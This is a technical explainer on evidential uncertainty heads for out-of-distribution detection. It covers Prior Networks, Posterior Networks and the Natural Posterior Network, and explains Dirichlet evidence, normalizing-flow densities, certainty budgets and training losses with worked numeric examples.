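# Posterior Networks and evidential uncertainty heads for out-of-distribution detection: how they estimate density and where their guarantees stop

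## What is an evidential uncertainty head, and why add a density to it?

An evidential uncertainty head is the last stage of a neural network classifier. For each input, it outputs a distribution over possible class probabilities instead of one fixed set of them. The narrower the distribution, the stronger the support for the prediction. Researchers began publishing such heads in 2018 as an alternative to ensembles that requires less computation. An ensemble runs several separately trained networks on the same input and measures uncertainty by how much they disagree, while an evidential head needs only one pass through one network. A density-based head also estimates how densely the training data fill the region around the input and uses that estimate to set the width of the distribution. The main designs are the Posterior Network (2020) and its successor, the Natural Posterior Network (2022).

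These heads are meant to flag out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which do not come from the distribution that produced the training data. For a network trained to classify MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, a new handwritten 7 is in-distribution and a picture of a shoe is OOD. An ordinary classifier cannot mark the shoe as OOD, because its final operation, softmax, converts raw scores into probabilities that sum to one over the ten digits. The shoe therefore gets a digit label, possibly with a high probability. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) demonstrates the problem with a handwritten 1 rotated step by step. A standard network labelled the image a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, with high softmax probabilities for these wrong labels.

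### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty remains no matter how much data one has. For example, after a million tosses of a fair coin, the next toss is still 50/50. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more data could remove it. *Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) gives the example of an image that shows an unknown object.

A single set of class probabilities cannot distinguish an ambiguous point from an unfamiliar one. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021), in their survey *Prior and Posterior Networks*, describe a problem with two classes whose data form overlapping clusters. A classifier may return 50/50 for a new point because the point lies in the overlap, where more data would change nothing, or because the classifier has no basis for a choice. A distribution over class probabilities can separate these cases by forming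 a narrow peak at 50/50 for the ambiguous point and lying flat for the unfamiliar one.

Papers differ in what they call "epistemic" uncertainty. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, use the term only for uncertainty about the network's weights and call the uncertainty caused by an unfamiliar input "distributional". Charpentier and colleagues call uncertainty from unfamiliar inputs epistemic too, and this report follows them.

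### The Dirichlet distribution, evidence and vacuity

Nearly all evidential classifiers use the Dirichlet distribution. With three classes one can picture a triangle in which each point is one possible set of class probabilities (p₁, p₂, p₃). The corners stand for certainty in a single class and the centre for equal probabilities. A Dirichlet distribution spreads density over this triangle, and one positive number per class, the concentration parameter αₖ, sets its shape. The density at a point is proportional to

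p₁^(α₁−1) · p₂^(α₂−1) · p₃^(α₃−1).

The parameters αₖ sum to α₀, and the mean probability of class k is αₖ/α₀. A class probability with mean m has variance m(1−m)/(α₀+1), so a larger α₀ makes a narrower peak.

| Distribution | Mean probabilities | Standard deviation of p₁ | Evidence | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dir(1, 1, 1) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.236 | 0 | 1 |
| Dir(50, 50, 50) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.038 | 147 | 0.02 |
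| Dir(100, 1, 1) | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.014 | 99 | 0.03 |

In Dir(1,1,1) every exponent is zero, so the density is flat and every set of class probabilities is equally plausible. This is the desired output for an OOD input. Dir(50,50,50) has the same mean but concentrates its density around the centre, which indicates strong evidence that the three classes are equally likely. Its aleatoric uncertainty is high and its epistemic uncertainty is low. Dir(100,1,1) concentrates its density near one corner, and both uncertainties are low. A classifier that reports only the mean gives the same output for Dir(1,1,1) and Dir(50,50,50).

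Malinin and Gales measure the difference with mutual information. They take the entropy of the mean probabilities, which measures how evenly these are spread, and subtract the average entropy of the individual sets of probabilities under the Dirichlet. The result is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which set is right. The entropy of the mean is 1.10 for both Dir(1,1,1) and Dir(50,50,50), but the mutual information is about 0.27 for the flat distribution and 0.007 for the peaked one.

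Concentration parameters also behave like counts, which gives the word "evidence" its meaning. If we start from Dir(1,1,1) and observe 49 labels of each class, the probability of those labels is p₁⁴⁹ · p₂⁴⁹ · p₃⁴⁹. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the starting density, so the exponents add and the result is Dir(50,50,50). If we instead observe 99 labels, all of class one, the result is Dir(100,1,1). In general, the new αₖ is the old αₖ plus the number of labels of class k.

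However, a classifier almost never receives the same image twice, so no such counts exist for a given input. An evidential head estimates them instead. The amount it adds to the starting parameters is called the evidence, or pseudo-count, and can be read as a number of imagined observations. Vacuity is the number of classes divided by α₀. It equals 1 when the evidence is zero and falls towards 0 as the evidence grows.

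Sensoy and colleagues give an example with ten classes. All ten Dirichlet parameters start at 1, and the head adds 40 units of evidence for one class, which gives Dir(41,1,…,1) with a total of 50. The vacuity is 10/50 = 0.2, and the mean probability of the favoured class is 41/50 = 0.82. In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) still interpret evidence as pseudo-counts and base their Bayesian account of the whole family of evidential methods on this interpretation. They acknowledge critics who found that the uncertainty does not vanish even with unlimited data.

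### How the early designs set the total

In practice, it is difficult to get a network to output a sensible α₀, and Malinin and Gales explain precisely why ordinary training does not do it. If a network's raw scores are z₁ to z_K and we set αₖ = exp(zₖ), the mean of the Dirichlet is exactly the softmax output. Adding the same constant to every score multiplies all the parameters by a common factor and leaves the mean unchanged. The usual cross-entropy loss depends only on that mean, so it is the same for Dir(1,1,1) and Dir(50,50,50). Training therefore leaves the total, α₀, undetermined, and it has to be set some other way.

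Malinin and Gales fixed it by training their Prior Network on two sets of data at once. For in-distribution inputs, the target is a sharp Dirichlet in the corner of the correct class. For a chosen set of OOD inputs, it is the flat Dirichlet with all parameters at 1. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from target to output, a standard measure of mismatch between two distributions. The designer picks the sharpness of the in-distribution target by hand. Malinin and Gales acknowledge that the true distribution of OOD inputs is unknown, and they propose either synthetic points at the edge of the training data or a different real dataset as a stand-in.

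Tests of OOD detection mostly report two scores, AUROC and AUPR. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a positive example gets a higher detection score than a negative one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect (*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, 2017). AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes what share of the flagged inputs are true positives as the threshold loosens. A detector that guesses at random has an AUPR roughly equal to the share of positives in the test set, which is why *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) stresses the need to state which class counts as positive. The two scores can differ widely. In a simulation with rare positives, *Metrics reloaded* (2022) reports an AUROC of 0.95 but an average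 precision, a measure closely related to AUPR, of 0.32. Malinin and Gales count OOD inputs as positive, while Charpentier and colleagues count in-distribution inputs as positive, so their AUPR figures are not comparable.

The Prior Network detected OOD inputs well by the standards of 2018. Trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested with street-view house numbers as OOD inputs, it reached an AUROC of 98.5, against 90.8 for the best score from an ordinary network. Another experiment showed more clearly that it could separate ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones, as it was designed to do. Malinin and Gales added heavy noise to MNIST digits during both training and testing, which raised the aleatoric uncertainty of every image. The task was to detect characters from other alphabets. The AUROC for the entropy of an ordinary network's probabilities fell from 98.8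 without noise to 58.4 with it, because noisy digits and foreign characters both produced spread-out probabilities. The AUROC for a measure of the width of the Prior Network's Dirichlet fell only from 100.0 to 99.8.

The original loss made ambiguous in-distribution inputs look like OOD inputs. Where classes overlap, similar inputs appear in training with different labels, so the corner targets average to a mixture with a peak in each corner. A single Dirichlet can cover several corners only by spreading out, which gives these inputs a low total. *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019) identified this problem and fixed it by swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence. The effective target is then a single Dirichlet whose parameters are the average of the corner targets' parameters. With three equally likely classes and corner targets of 101, 1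 and 1, that average is about 34.3 for each class, which gives a peak at the centre. Classification error on CIFAR-10 fell from 14.7% to 7.5%, slightly below the 8.0% of a standard network.

Results still depended on the choice of OOD training examples. For a model trained on CIFAR-100, Malinin and Gales used TinyImageNet, another photographic dataset, as OOD training data. The model separated CIFAR-100 perfectly from a set of scene photographs, but its AUROC against CIFAR-10 was only 57.8, compared with 76.5 for an ensemble of five ordinary networks. They blamed the OOD training set and the quality of the classifier, and left the choice of a better set as an open problem.

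Sensoy and colleagues avoided OOD examples altogether. In evidential deep learning, the name they gave their design, the network's last layer passes its scores through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and the results are the evidence. Each concentration parameter is the evidence plus 1. The main part of the loss is the expected squared error between the true label and a set of probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet. It works out as a sum over classes of

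(yₖ − p̂ₖ)² + p̂ₖ(1 − p̂ₖ)/(α₀ + 1),

where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, and p̂ₖ is the mean probability. The left-hand term is the error of the mean, and the right-hand term is the variance, which shrinks as evidence grows. A penalty then pulls evidence for the wrong classes towards zero, at a weight that rises over the first ten passes through the data so that the network does not settle on the flat distribution too early.

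The design reduced accuracy on MNIST only slightly, to 99.3% from 99.4% for a plain network. Sensoy and colleagues also tested a digit classifier on letters, and a network trained on five CIFAR-10 classes on the remaining five. In both tests, the evidential network's probabilities were closer to uniform than those of dropout, an ensemble and several Bayesian networks. To be fair to rivals without a vacuity score, they compared all methods by the entropy of the mean probabilities. The comparison shows that the evidential network makes less confident predictions on OOD images, but it does not test whether the head can distinguish an unfamiliar image from an ambiguous one.

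Yoon and Kim (2025) ran that test in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*. They trained a standard evidential network on a mixture of clean and deliberately ambiguous digits, then gave it images of clothing. The epistemic uncertainty of the ambiguous digits overlapped heavily with that of the clothing, and even some clean digits scored high. To address this, they use a more flexible distribution that can have several peaks. Liu and colleagues survey other recent variants, which tune the strength of the starting parameters, regularise the evidence or strengthen it for correctly classified examples.

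### What a density changes

All of this fixes the evidence only on training inputs, and elsewhere it can take any value. In an example from Ulmer and colleagues, which uses measurements of three iris species, an evidential network correctly returned a nearly flat Dirichlet for a flower far from all three clusters, while an ensemble of 50 networks still favoured two of the species. But they stress that ordinary training gives a network no incentive to be uncertain far from its training data. The penalty of Sensoy and colleagues applies only to training examples, and the OOD set of a Prior Network covers only the kinds of input someone chose to include.

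Charpentier and colleagues object that nothing bounds the sum of a Prior Network's α₀ over the whole input space. The sum can far exceed the number of training examples, which in effect counts observations where none occurred. For example, along a single input direction x, a ReLU output such as max(0, wx + b) with positive w keeps rising as x grows, even far from the training data. A theorem about ReLU classifiers establishes similar overconfidence for ordinary softmax outputs. When Charpentier and colleagues trained a Prior Network on MNIST with random noise as its OOD set, its confidence increased away from the data. Using noise put the Prior Network at a disadvantage, since Malinin and Gales had used real images. With clothing images as the OOD set, its AUPR was 100 for detecting clothing but only 78 for Japanese characters.

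A normalized probability density prevents a network from assigning arbitrarily high evidence everywhere, because the density must integrate to 1 over the space on which it is defined. Multiplying it by the number of training examples, N, gives evidence that integrates to N, a total that Charpentier and colleagues call a certainty budget. Fitting the density to the data raises it where training examples are common, so it must be lower elsewhere.

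Because the total evidence cannot exceed N, a region where evidence is at least c can have a volume of at most N/c. With 1,000 training examples, evidence of 10 or more can occupy at most 100 units of volume, in a space that extends without limit. A network can therefore learn from in-distribution data alone, without hand-picked targets, to give low evidence to OOD inputs. The constraint limits only the amount of evidence, and the fitted density determines where it is placed. Charpentier and colleagues fit that density to a short vector that the network computes from the input, so the limit holds in the space of those vectors and not directly in the space of images.

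## How does a Posterior Network turn a density into a confidence?

A Posterior Network measures how densely the training examples of each class surround an input and treats the result as a number of observations of that class. The calculation starts with an encoder, an ordinary neural network without its final classification layer, which maps the input x to a short vector z. One density model per class then evaluates how common such a vector is among the training examples of that class. For class k, the head calculates

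βₖ = Nₖ · p(z | k) and αₖ = 1 + βₖ.

Here Nₖ is the number of training examples in class k, p(z | k) is the density of class k at z, βₖ is the evidence and αₖ is the Dirichlet concentration parameter. The added 1 is the flat prior, so an input with no evidence for any class gets the flat Dirichlet distribution.

### From an image to a point in latent space

The encoder can have almost any architecture. Charpentier and colleagues used three fully connected layers for tables of measurements, added three convolutional layers before them for images, and also tried larger image networks such as VGG16. The encoder outputs a vector z with H coordinates, whatever the input size. The default is H = 6, so the encoder reduces the 28 × 28 = 784 pixel values of an MNIST image to six numbers. They found that H need not exceed the number of classes, since one dimension per class is enough to give each class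 its own direction in the latent space, where z lies.

Before z reaches the density models, it passes through batch normalization, which subtracts each coordinate's average over the current batch of training examples and divides by its standard deviation. This keeps the training points centred near the origin with a spread of about 1 in each coordinate. The averages and standard deviations are fixed after training, so an unusual input can still land far from the training points.

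Charpentier and colleagues added this step because it made training more stable. Without it, the encoder can stop learning. Suppose each density starts out as a standard Gaussian in six dimensions. Its value at the origin is 1/(2π)³, or about 0.004. At a point where every coordinate equals 10, the value is smaller by a factor of e³⁰⁰, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. The evidence and its gradient are then zero too. Training uses the gradient to adjust the weights, so it could not correct an encoder that placed its outputs there.

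### How a normalizing flow measures density

Each class needs a density that can take an irregular shape and still integrate to 1. A normalizing flow provides one. It is an invertible learned map g from the latent space to a second space, where the density is a standard Gaussian. To find the density at z, we move z to g(z), look up the Gaussian density there, and correct for any stretching along the way:

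p(z) = p₀(g(z)) · |det J(z)|.

In this change-of-variables formula, p₀ is the Gaussian density and J(z) is the matrix of partial derivatives of g at z. The absolute value of the determinant of J(z) is the factor by which g scales the volume of a very small region around z, as *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (2019) explains.

The simplest case has one dimension and the map g(z) = 2z. The standard Gaussian density at 0 is 0.399, and g doubles every length, so the density at z = 0 is 0.399 × 2 = 0.798. The curve is twice as tall as the standard Gaussian and half as wide. Without the factor of 2, it would be half as wide but no taller, so its area would be one half instead of 1.

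A single simple map cannot produce a complicated shape, so a flow applies several in a row. Their determinants multiply, so the log-density is the Gaussian log-density at the final point plus the sum of the log-determinants. The density integrates to 1 however many maps the flow uses. Because of this exact normalization, the Posterior Network has a certainty budget of Nₖ for class k and N across all classes.

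### The radial flow

The default Posterior Network uses radial flows, which come from Rezende and Mohamed (2015), in *Variational Inference with Normalizing Flows*. Each layer moves points towards or away from a learned centre z₀:

g(z) = z + b · h(r) · (z − z₀), with h(r) = 1/(a + r).

Here r is the distance from z to z₀, and a and b are learned numbers, with a > 0. Each point keeps its direction from z₀, but its distance changes from r to r · (1 + b/(a + r)). *The Expressive Power of a Class of Normalizing Flow Models* (2020) describes this as a nonlinear scaling about z₀ in polar coordinates.

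This geometry makes the determinant easy to find. A small region at distance r has one radial direction and H − 1 directions along the surface of the sphere around z₀. The map stretches each direction along the surface by the ratio of the new distance to the old one, 1 + b/(a + r). It stretches the radial direction by the derivative of the new distance with respect to r, which is 1 + ab/(a + r)². The volume therefore changes by

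(1 + b/(a + r))^(H−1) · (1 + ab/(a + r)²).

At the centre, where r = 0, this expression simplifies to (1 + b/a)^H. With H = 6, a = 1 and b = 1, the layer makes the density at z₀ 2⁶ = 64 times the Gaussian density at the same point. With b = −0.5, the factor is 1/64, so the layer lowers the density around z₀. For a = b = 1, the factor falls to about 1.6 at a distance of 10 and approaches 1 farther out, where the layer shifts points by almost b. A layer reshapes the density mainly near its centre, and several layers with different centres can build an irregular shape. Rezende and Mohamed show two successive transformations that turn a single round Gaussian into a distribution with two peaks.

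The map must not send two points to the same place, because the formula would then fail. The new distance must therefore increase with r. The radial stretch is positive at every distance if b is greater than −a, and Rezende and Mohamed guarantee this by learning an unrestricted number and converting it to a value of b above −a.

They also use their flows in the opposite direction, turning Gaussian samples into a flexible distribution. An expansion in that direction lowers the density because it spreads the samples out. A Posterior Network has to evaluate the density at a given z, so it is easier to apply the radial formula from z to the Gaussian. Applying it in the other direction would require the inverse of each layer, which exists but has no closed form, according to *Normalizing Flows* (2019).

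The default model has six radial layers per class. Each layer has 8 parameters (six coordinates for z₀, plus a and b), so the formula gives 48 per class. Charpentier and colleagues count 80, which would take ten layers. Either figure is tiny compared with VGG16's 138 million parameters.

Charpentier and colleagues also tried mixtures of Gaussians and a larger flow, the inverse autoregressive flow, whose layers contain small neural networks. All worked reasonably well, although the mixtures trained less stably. They chose the radial flow as a compromise between flexibility, stability and size. A reviewer of their paper asked whether a model for ImageNet, an image collection with 1,000 classes, would need 1,000 flows. It would in this design, but *Natural Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues, 2021), which introduces the successor model, replaces them with a single density.

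### From densities to a prediction

The predicted probability of class k is the mean of the Dirichlet distribution, αₖ/α₀. With K classes, this is

(1 + Nₖ · p(z | k)) / (K + Σⱼ Nⱼ · p(z | j)).

Bayes' rule puts the expression in a more revealing form. The share of class k in the training data is P(k) = Nₖ/N, and the overall density at z is p(z) = Σⱼ P(j) · p(z | j). The evidence for class k is then N · P(k) · p(z | k) = N · p(z) · P(k | z), where P(k | z) is the class posterior, the probability of class k given the position z. The mean becomes

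(1 + N · p(z) · P(k | z)) / (K + N · p(z)).

The Dirichlet mean is a weighted average of the class posterior and the uniform probability 1/K. The uniform probability has weight K/(K + N · p(z)), which equals the vacuity because α₀ = K + N · p(z). The mean approaches the class posterior as the density grows and the vacuity falls towards 0, and it approaches 1/K as the density falls to 0 and the vacuity rises to 1. The variance of each class probability shrinks as the density grows, roughly in proportion to 1/(N · p(z)).

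A small example shows both limits at work. It has three classes with 100 training examples each.

| Position of z | Densities | α | Mean prediction | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among examples of class one | 0.5, 0.01, 0 | 51, 2, 1 | 0.944, 0.037, 0.019 | 0.06 |
| Where classes one and two overlap | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 51, 51, 1 | 0.495, 0.495, 0.010 | 0.03 |
| Far away, but nearest to class one | 0.0001, 0.000002, 0 | 1.01, 1.0002, 1 | 0.336, 0.332, 0.332 | 0.997 |
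| Far away, equally near to all | 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.0001 | 1.01, 1.01, 1.01 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.99 |

For the point among examples of class one, the evidence is 100 × 0.5 = 50 for class one, 100 × 0.01 = 1 for class two, and 0 for class three. Adding the prior gives α = (51, 2, 1) with a total of 54, so the predicted probability of class one is 51/54 = 0.944. The class posterior for class one is 50/51 = 0.980, so adding the prior lowers the prediction slightly.

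The far-away point nearest to class one has densities in the same ratio of 50 to 1 to 0, so its class posterior is also 0.980, and a classifier that compared only relative densities would be equally confident at both points. The Posterior Network predicts 0.336 for the far-away point because evidence of 0.01 is negligible next to the prior of 1. The prediction is also split in the overlap between two classes, but the vacuity there is low.

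Whether a density counts as low depends on the size of the training set, because what matters is the size of N · p(z) relative to K. With a million examples per class instead of 100, a density of 0.0001 would give evidence of 100 for each class, and the Dirichlet distribution would have a sharp peak at its centre. Similarly, at a density of 0.5, a class with 1,000 examples has evidence of 500 and a class with 10 examples has evidence of 5, so an input in the middle of a rare class can have a fairly high vacuity.

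Charpentier and colleagues derive these limits for a fixed encoder and fixed densities. The high-density limit is the class posterior implied by the fitted densities. They describe it as the true distribution over classes, but that is correct only if the fitted densities are. They also interpret βₖ as a number of observations at z, but unlike a count, a density depends on the scale of the latent space.

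### The training loss

Ordinary cross-entropy leaves the width of the Dirichlet distribution undetermined, so Charpentier and colleagues use the expected cross-entropy, which Biloš, Charpentier and Günnemann (2019), in *Uncertainty on Asynchronous Time Event Prediction*, introduced for predicting the next event in a sequence. It is the average of −log pₜ over all sets of class probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet, where t is the correct class. With an entropy term added, the loss for one training example is

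ψ(α₀) − ψ(αₜ) − λ · entropy(Dir(α)), with λ = 10⁻⁵.

The digamma function ψ is the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. When the concentrations are whole numbers, the difference ψ(α₀) − ψ(αₜ) is the sum of 1/j from j = αₜ to j = α₀ − 1. For α = (51, 2, 1), the difference is 1/51 + 1/52 + 1/53 ≈ 0.058 if class one is correct. If class two is correct, the sum runs from 1/2 to 1/53 and comes to 3.56, a heavy penalty for confidence in the wrong class.

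The appendix of the Posterior Network paper gives the expected cross-entropy with the wrong sign, as ψ(αₜ) − ψ(α₀). The error comes from Biloš and colleagues, who define the quantity correctly but drop the minus sign in their closed-form expression. Minimizing the printed version would reduce the evidence for the correct class.

The expected cross-entropy is 1.5 for the flat Dir(1,1,1) and 1.105 for the peaked Dir(50,50,50), while ordinary cross-entropy is log 3 = 1.099 for both. Expected cross-entropy is never below ordinary cross-entropy, and the difference shrinks toward zero as the Dirichlet narrows. Minimizing expected cross-entropy therefore increases the evidence at training points, even where classes overlap and the best prediction is an even split.

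The entropy term works against this increase. A Dirichlet distribution has the highest entropy when it is flat, so subtracting the entropy from the loss favours wide distributions. With λ = 10⁻⁵, however, the term has little effect. Moving from Dir(1,1,1) to Dir(51,2,1) lowers the entropy from −0.69 to −5.41, which adds only 0.00005 to the loss. If class one is correct, the same move reduces the expected cross-entropy from 1.5 to 0.058. Charpentier and colleagues report that their results depended little on λ, and the Python library probly still uses 10⁻⁵ as its default. In the library's paper, *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) found the Posterior Network among the weakest methods in their OOD tests on ImageNet.

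With λ = 1, the loss would equal, up to a constant, the negative of the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a common training objective for approximating a Bayesian posterior, with the flat Dirichlet as the prior. The meta-review of Charpentier and colleagues' paper criticized the submitted version for presenting the loss as new without making this connection, and the published version includes it. If λ were 1 and the network could output any evidence, the best output for a single labelled example would be evidence of exactly 1 for the observed class, which matches the Bayesian update after one observation.

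A smaller λ changes that optimum. In *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026) prove that, for evidential networks with unconstrained evidence, minimizing a loss of this form is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence from the network's output to a Dirichlet with evidence of 1/λ for the observed class. At λ = 10⁻⁵, that target is 100,000, as if each label had occurred 100,000 times. This resembles the sharp target that Malinin and Gales set by hand for their Prior Network, except that λ determines it here. Unlike an unconstrained network, a Posterior Network must also obey the certainty budget, which can keep its evidence well below the target.

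### Why the encoder and the densities train together

The encoder and the flows are differentiable, so one loss can train them together. For a training image of a 7, the expected cross-entropy falls when the density of class 7 at z rises and when the densities of the other classes fall. Training can change the flows to move class 7's density towards z, or change the encoder to move z towards a region where class 7 is already dense. The encoder thus learns positions that suit the simple radial flows, and the flows adapt to those positions.

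No separate objective trains the flows to match the distribution of the training points. Densities are usually fitted by maximum likelihood, which maximizes the average log-density of the data. A tenfold increase in density at a point always adds log 10 ≈ 2.3 to that point's term in the average. Under the Posterior Network's loss, the benefit of such an increase shrinks as the evidence grows. With three classes and all the evidence on the correct one, the expected cross-entropy is 0.17 at evidence of 10, 0.020 at 100 and 0.002 at 1,000. Once the evidence is high enough for a confident correct prediction, the loss does little to make the density more accurate.

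The certainty budget also limits the total evidence but not the evidence at any one point. If the encoder packs the examples of a class into a smaller region, the flow can concentrate its density there, which raises the evidence at those points while the integral stays at Nₖ. Batch normalization fixes the spread of all the encoded examples together but not the spread within each class. When points are packed tightly enough, only the entropy term limits their evidence, at about 100,000.

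The alternative is to train a classifier first, then freeze its encoder and fit the flows, which lets a user add uncertainty estimates to an existing model. Charpentier and colleagues found that this can work with batch normalization, but that joint training generally gave better results. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that joint training also did better on most measures across a wider family of models that estimate uncertainty in a single pass. The same study found that the Natural Posterior Network improved on some measures when its encoder and its uncertainty head had different learning rates.

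Carlotti and colleagues instead train the classifier and the density estimator separately. Their method works with any classifier, including those that cannot be trained with gradients, such as random forests. In their tests, it detected OOD images better than a Posterior Network, but it also used a different formula for the evidence and different density estimators, so the improvement may not come from separate training.

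### Why the density sits on a small learned space

Charpentier and colleagues give several reasons not to estimate density on the raw pixels, although a flow could do so in principle. Such flows need much more computation, and classification may not require a model of every pixel. Density estimation also becomes harder as the number of dimensions grows, because a fixed number of examples covers a smaller part of the space. They add that deep generative models fitted to whole images had sometimes failed to separate OOD images from in-distribution ones.

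The evidence formula would also be hard to use in 784 dimensions. The peak of a standard Gaussian is about 0.004 in six dimensions but about 10⁻³¹³ in 784. Halving the Gaussian's width in every direction multiplies its peak by 64 in six dimensions and by about 10²³⁶ in 784. Multiplying such densities by a few thousand training examples would give evidence that was either practically zero or enormous. In six dimensions the evidence stays manageable. Charpentier and colleagues trained on 60% of MNIST, or about 4,200 images per digit. A standard Gaussian would give evidence of at most 4,200 × 0.004, or about 17, and a single radial layer with a = b = 1 centred at the origin would raise that peak to about 1,080.

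Estimating the density in a learned space also lets the labels influence it. Two photographs of the same kind of animal can differ in almost every pixel because of background and lighting, but an encoder trained to classify them can place them close together. The density then depends on the features that matter for the task.

Density estimation on raw pixels can still work for simple images. Carlotti and colleagues fitted a flow directly to the 784 pixels of MNIST images and separated the digits almost perfectly from Japanese and other handwritten characters. For the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, they too switched to learned features, with 640 dimensions, and used Gaussians instead of a flow.

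The encoder discards information when it reduces 784 pixel values to six numbers, so very different images can end up at the same z and get identical evidence. The reviewer who asked about ImageNet also raised this problem, and suggested that a density on learned features may show whether the model can classify an input rather than whether the input itself is anomalous.

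## How did later models change the way density is estimated?

In a Posterior Network, the total of the class densities determines how much evidence an input receives, and their ratios determine the predicted class. Later designs instead use a classifier to predict the class probabilities and a single density over all the training data to control the confidence. These designs differ in where they fit the density and in whether they train it together with the classifier.

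### One flow and a linear decoder

The Natural Posterior Network keeps the encoder, which maps an input x to a latent vector z, but replaces the class-specific flows with a linear decoder and a single normalizing flow over the latent vectors of all classes. The flow's density at z, multiplied by the certainty budget, is the evidence n. The budget was previously the number of training examples, but is now a constant that is usually set higher for latent spaces with more dimensions. The decoder, equivalent to the last layer of an ordinary classifier, turns z into a prediction χ (chi). For classification, χ is a softmax output with one probability per class.

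The head then combines the prediction with a prior:

χ_post = (n_prior · χ_prior + n · χ) / (n_prior + n), and n_post = n_prior + n.

The result is an average of the prior prediction and the network's prediction, each weighted by its evidence. With K classes, Charpentier and colleagues set every entry of χ_prior to 1/K and n_prior to K. The Dirichlet concentrations, which are the entries of n_post · χ_post, are then αₖ = 1 + n · χₖ. An input with no evidence (n = 0) therefore gets the flat Dirichlet, as in the Posterior Network.

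Suppose there are three classes, the decoder outputs χ = (0.9, 0.08, 0.02) and the flow gives evidence n = 27. The prior contributes 3 × 1/3 = 1 to each class, so the first entry of χ_post is (1 + 24.3)/30 = 0.843. The other two are 0.105 and 0.051, and the vacuity is 3/30 = 0.1. If the decoder gives the same output for an input with n = 0.3, the prediction becomes (0.385, 0.310, 0.305) and the vacuity rises to 0.91.

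Like any softmax output, χ can approach certainty far from the training data. Only a low n can cancel this confidence, so Charpentier and colleagues prove a theorem about how n behaves there.

A badly fitted flow cannot change the predicted class. The prior adds the same amount to every class, so the class with the largest entry in χ also has the largest entry in χ_post. In a Posterior Network, by contrast, an error in one class's density can change the prediction.

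A single flow is also faster. For a batch of 4,096 CIFAR-10 images, the Natural Posterior Network took 76 milliseconds and the Posterior Network 89, while comparable models without a flow took 62. The difference between the two posterior networks is modest with ten classes but grows with the number of classes.

Charpentier and colleagues also tested latent spaces of 4, 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, and found that 4 gave clearly worse results than 16 or 32 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of hourly bike rentals. They attribute this to four dimensions being too few to hold the information needed for the prediction. Sixteen radial flow layers in 16 dimensions worked very well, whereas the Posterior Network's default is six layers in six dimensions. They also tried masked autoregressive flows, in which each coordinate gets a shift and a scale computed from the coordinates before it. The type of flow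 made little difference, except that autoregressive flows did better when they modelled bike rentals as counts.

### Regression and counts

Nothing in the update requires the target to be a class. It works for any distribution in the exponential family, a large group that includes the categorical, Normal and Poisson distributions. Their densities have the form

h(y) · exp(θ · u(y) − A(θ)),

where θ holds the parameters, h(y) is a factor that does not depend on them and A(θ) makes the total probability 1. The function u(y) gives the sufficient statistics, which are all that one needs to know about an observation y to estimate θ. For a count, u(y) is y itself. For a real number with a Normal distribution, it is the pair (y, y²).

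Each of these distributions has a conjugate prior, a distribution over θ that keeps its form after a Bayesian update. The prior has two parameters, χ and n, where χ is the average of u(y) over n hypothetical observations. After a real observation, χ becomes the average over the hypothetical and real observations together. The Natural Posterior Network performs the same update, but replaces the real observation with hypothetical ones that it predicts for each input.

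| Target | Conjugate prior | What χ averages | Prior χ | Prior n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Dirichlet | Class indicators (0 or 1) | 1/K for each class | K |
| Real number (Normal) | Normal-Inverse-Gamma | y and y² | 0 and 100 | 1 |
| Count (Poisson) | Gamma | y | 1 | 1 |

The Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution describes an unknown mean and an unknown variance together. Its usual form has four parameters, μ₀, λ, α and β, where λ acts as a pseudo-count for the mean and 2α as a separate one for the variance. The Natural Posterior Network sets both pseudo-counts equal to n, so a single density can control both. The first entry of χ is the predicted mean μ₀, and the second is μ₀² + 2β/n. Subtracting the square of the first entry from the second gives the implied variance, 2β/n.

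Charpentier and colleagues rescale the regression targets to mean 0 and variance 1, so the prior, with mean 0 and variance 100, is very wide. Suppose the decoder predicts a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, which gives χ = (2, 5). With evidence of 99, the posterior mean is 198/100 = 1.98 and the average of y² is (100 + 495)/100 = 5.95, so the variance is 5.95 − 1.98² ≈ 2.03. With evidence of 0.01, the mean falls to about 0.02 and the variance rises to about 99.

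Regression differs from classification in two ways. Low evidence widens the predictive distribution and also moves its centre towards the average training target, so the quality of the flow affects accuracy. The prior's influence fades slowly as evidence grows. In this example, the prior counts as one imagined observation with y² = 100. Even with evidence of 99, it adds about 1 to the average over 100 observations, which roughly doubles the variance.

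For counts, the Gamma distribution describes an unknown rate, with χ as its mean. If the decoder predicts 200 bike rentals an hour and the evidence is 49, the posterior rate is (1 + 9,800)/50 ≈ 196. With evidence of 0.01, it is about 3. This prior is a poor description of ignorance about bike rentals, although Charpentier and colleagues describe their priors as safe defaults. The prior puts 95% of its probability on rates below 3 an hour, in a dataset where the model's typical error was about 50 rentals. Someone who read only the predicted rate for an unfamiliar input would see a precise and badly wrong number, so the evidence has to be reported with it.

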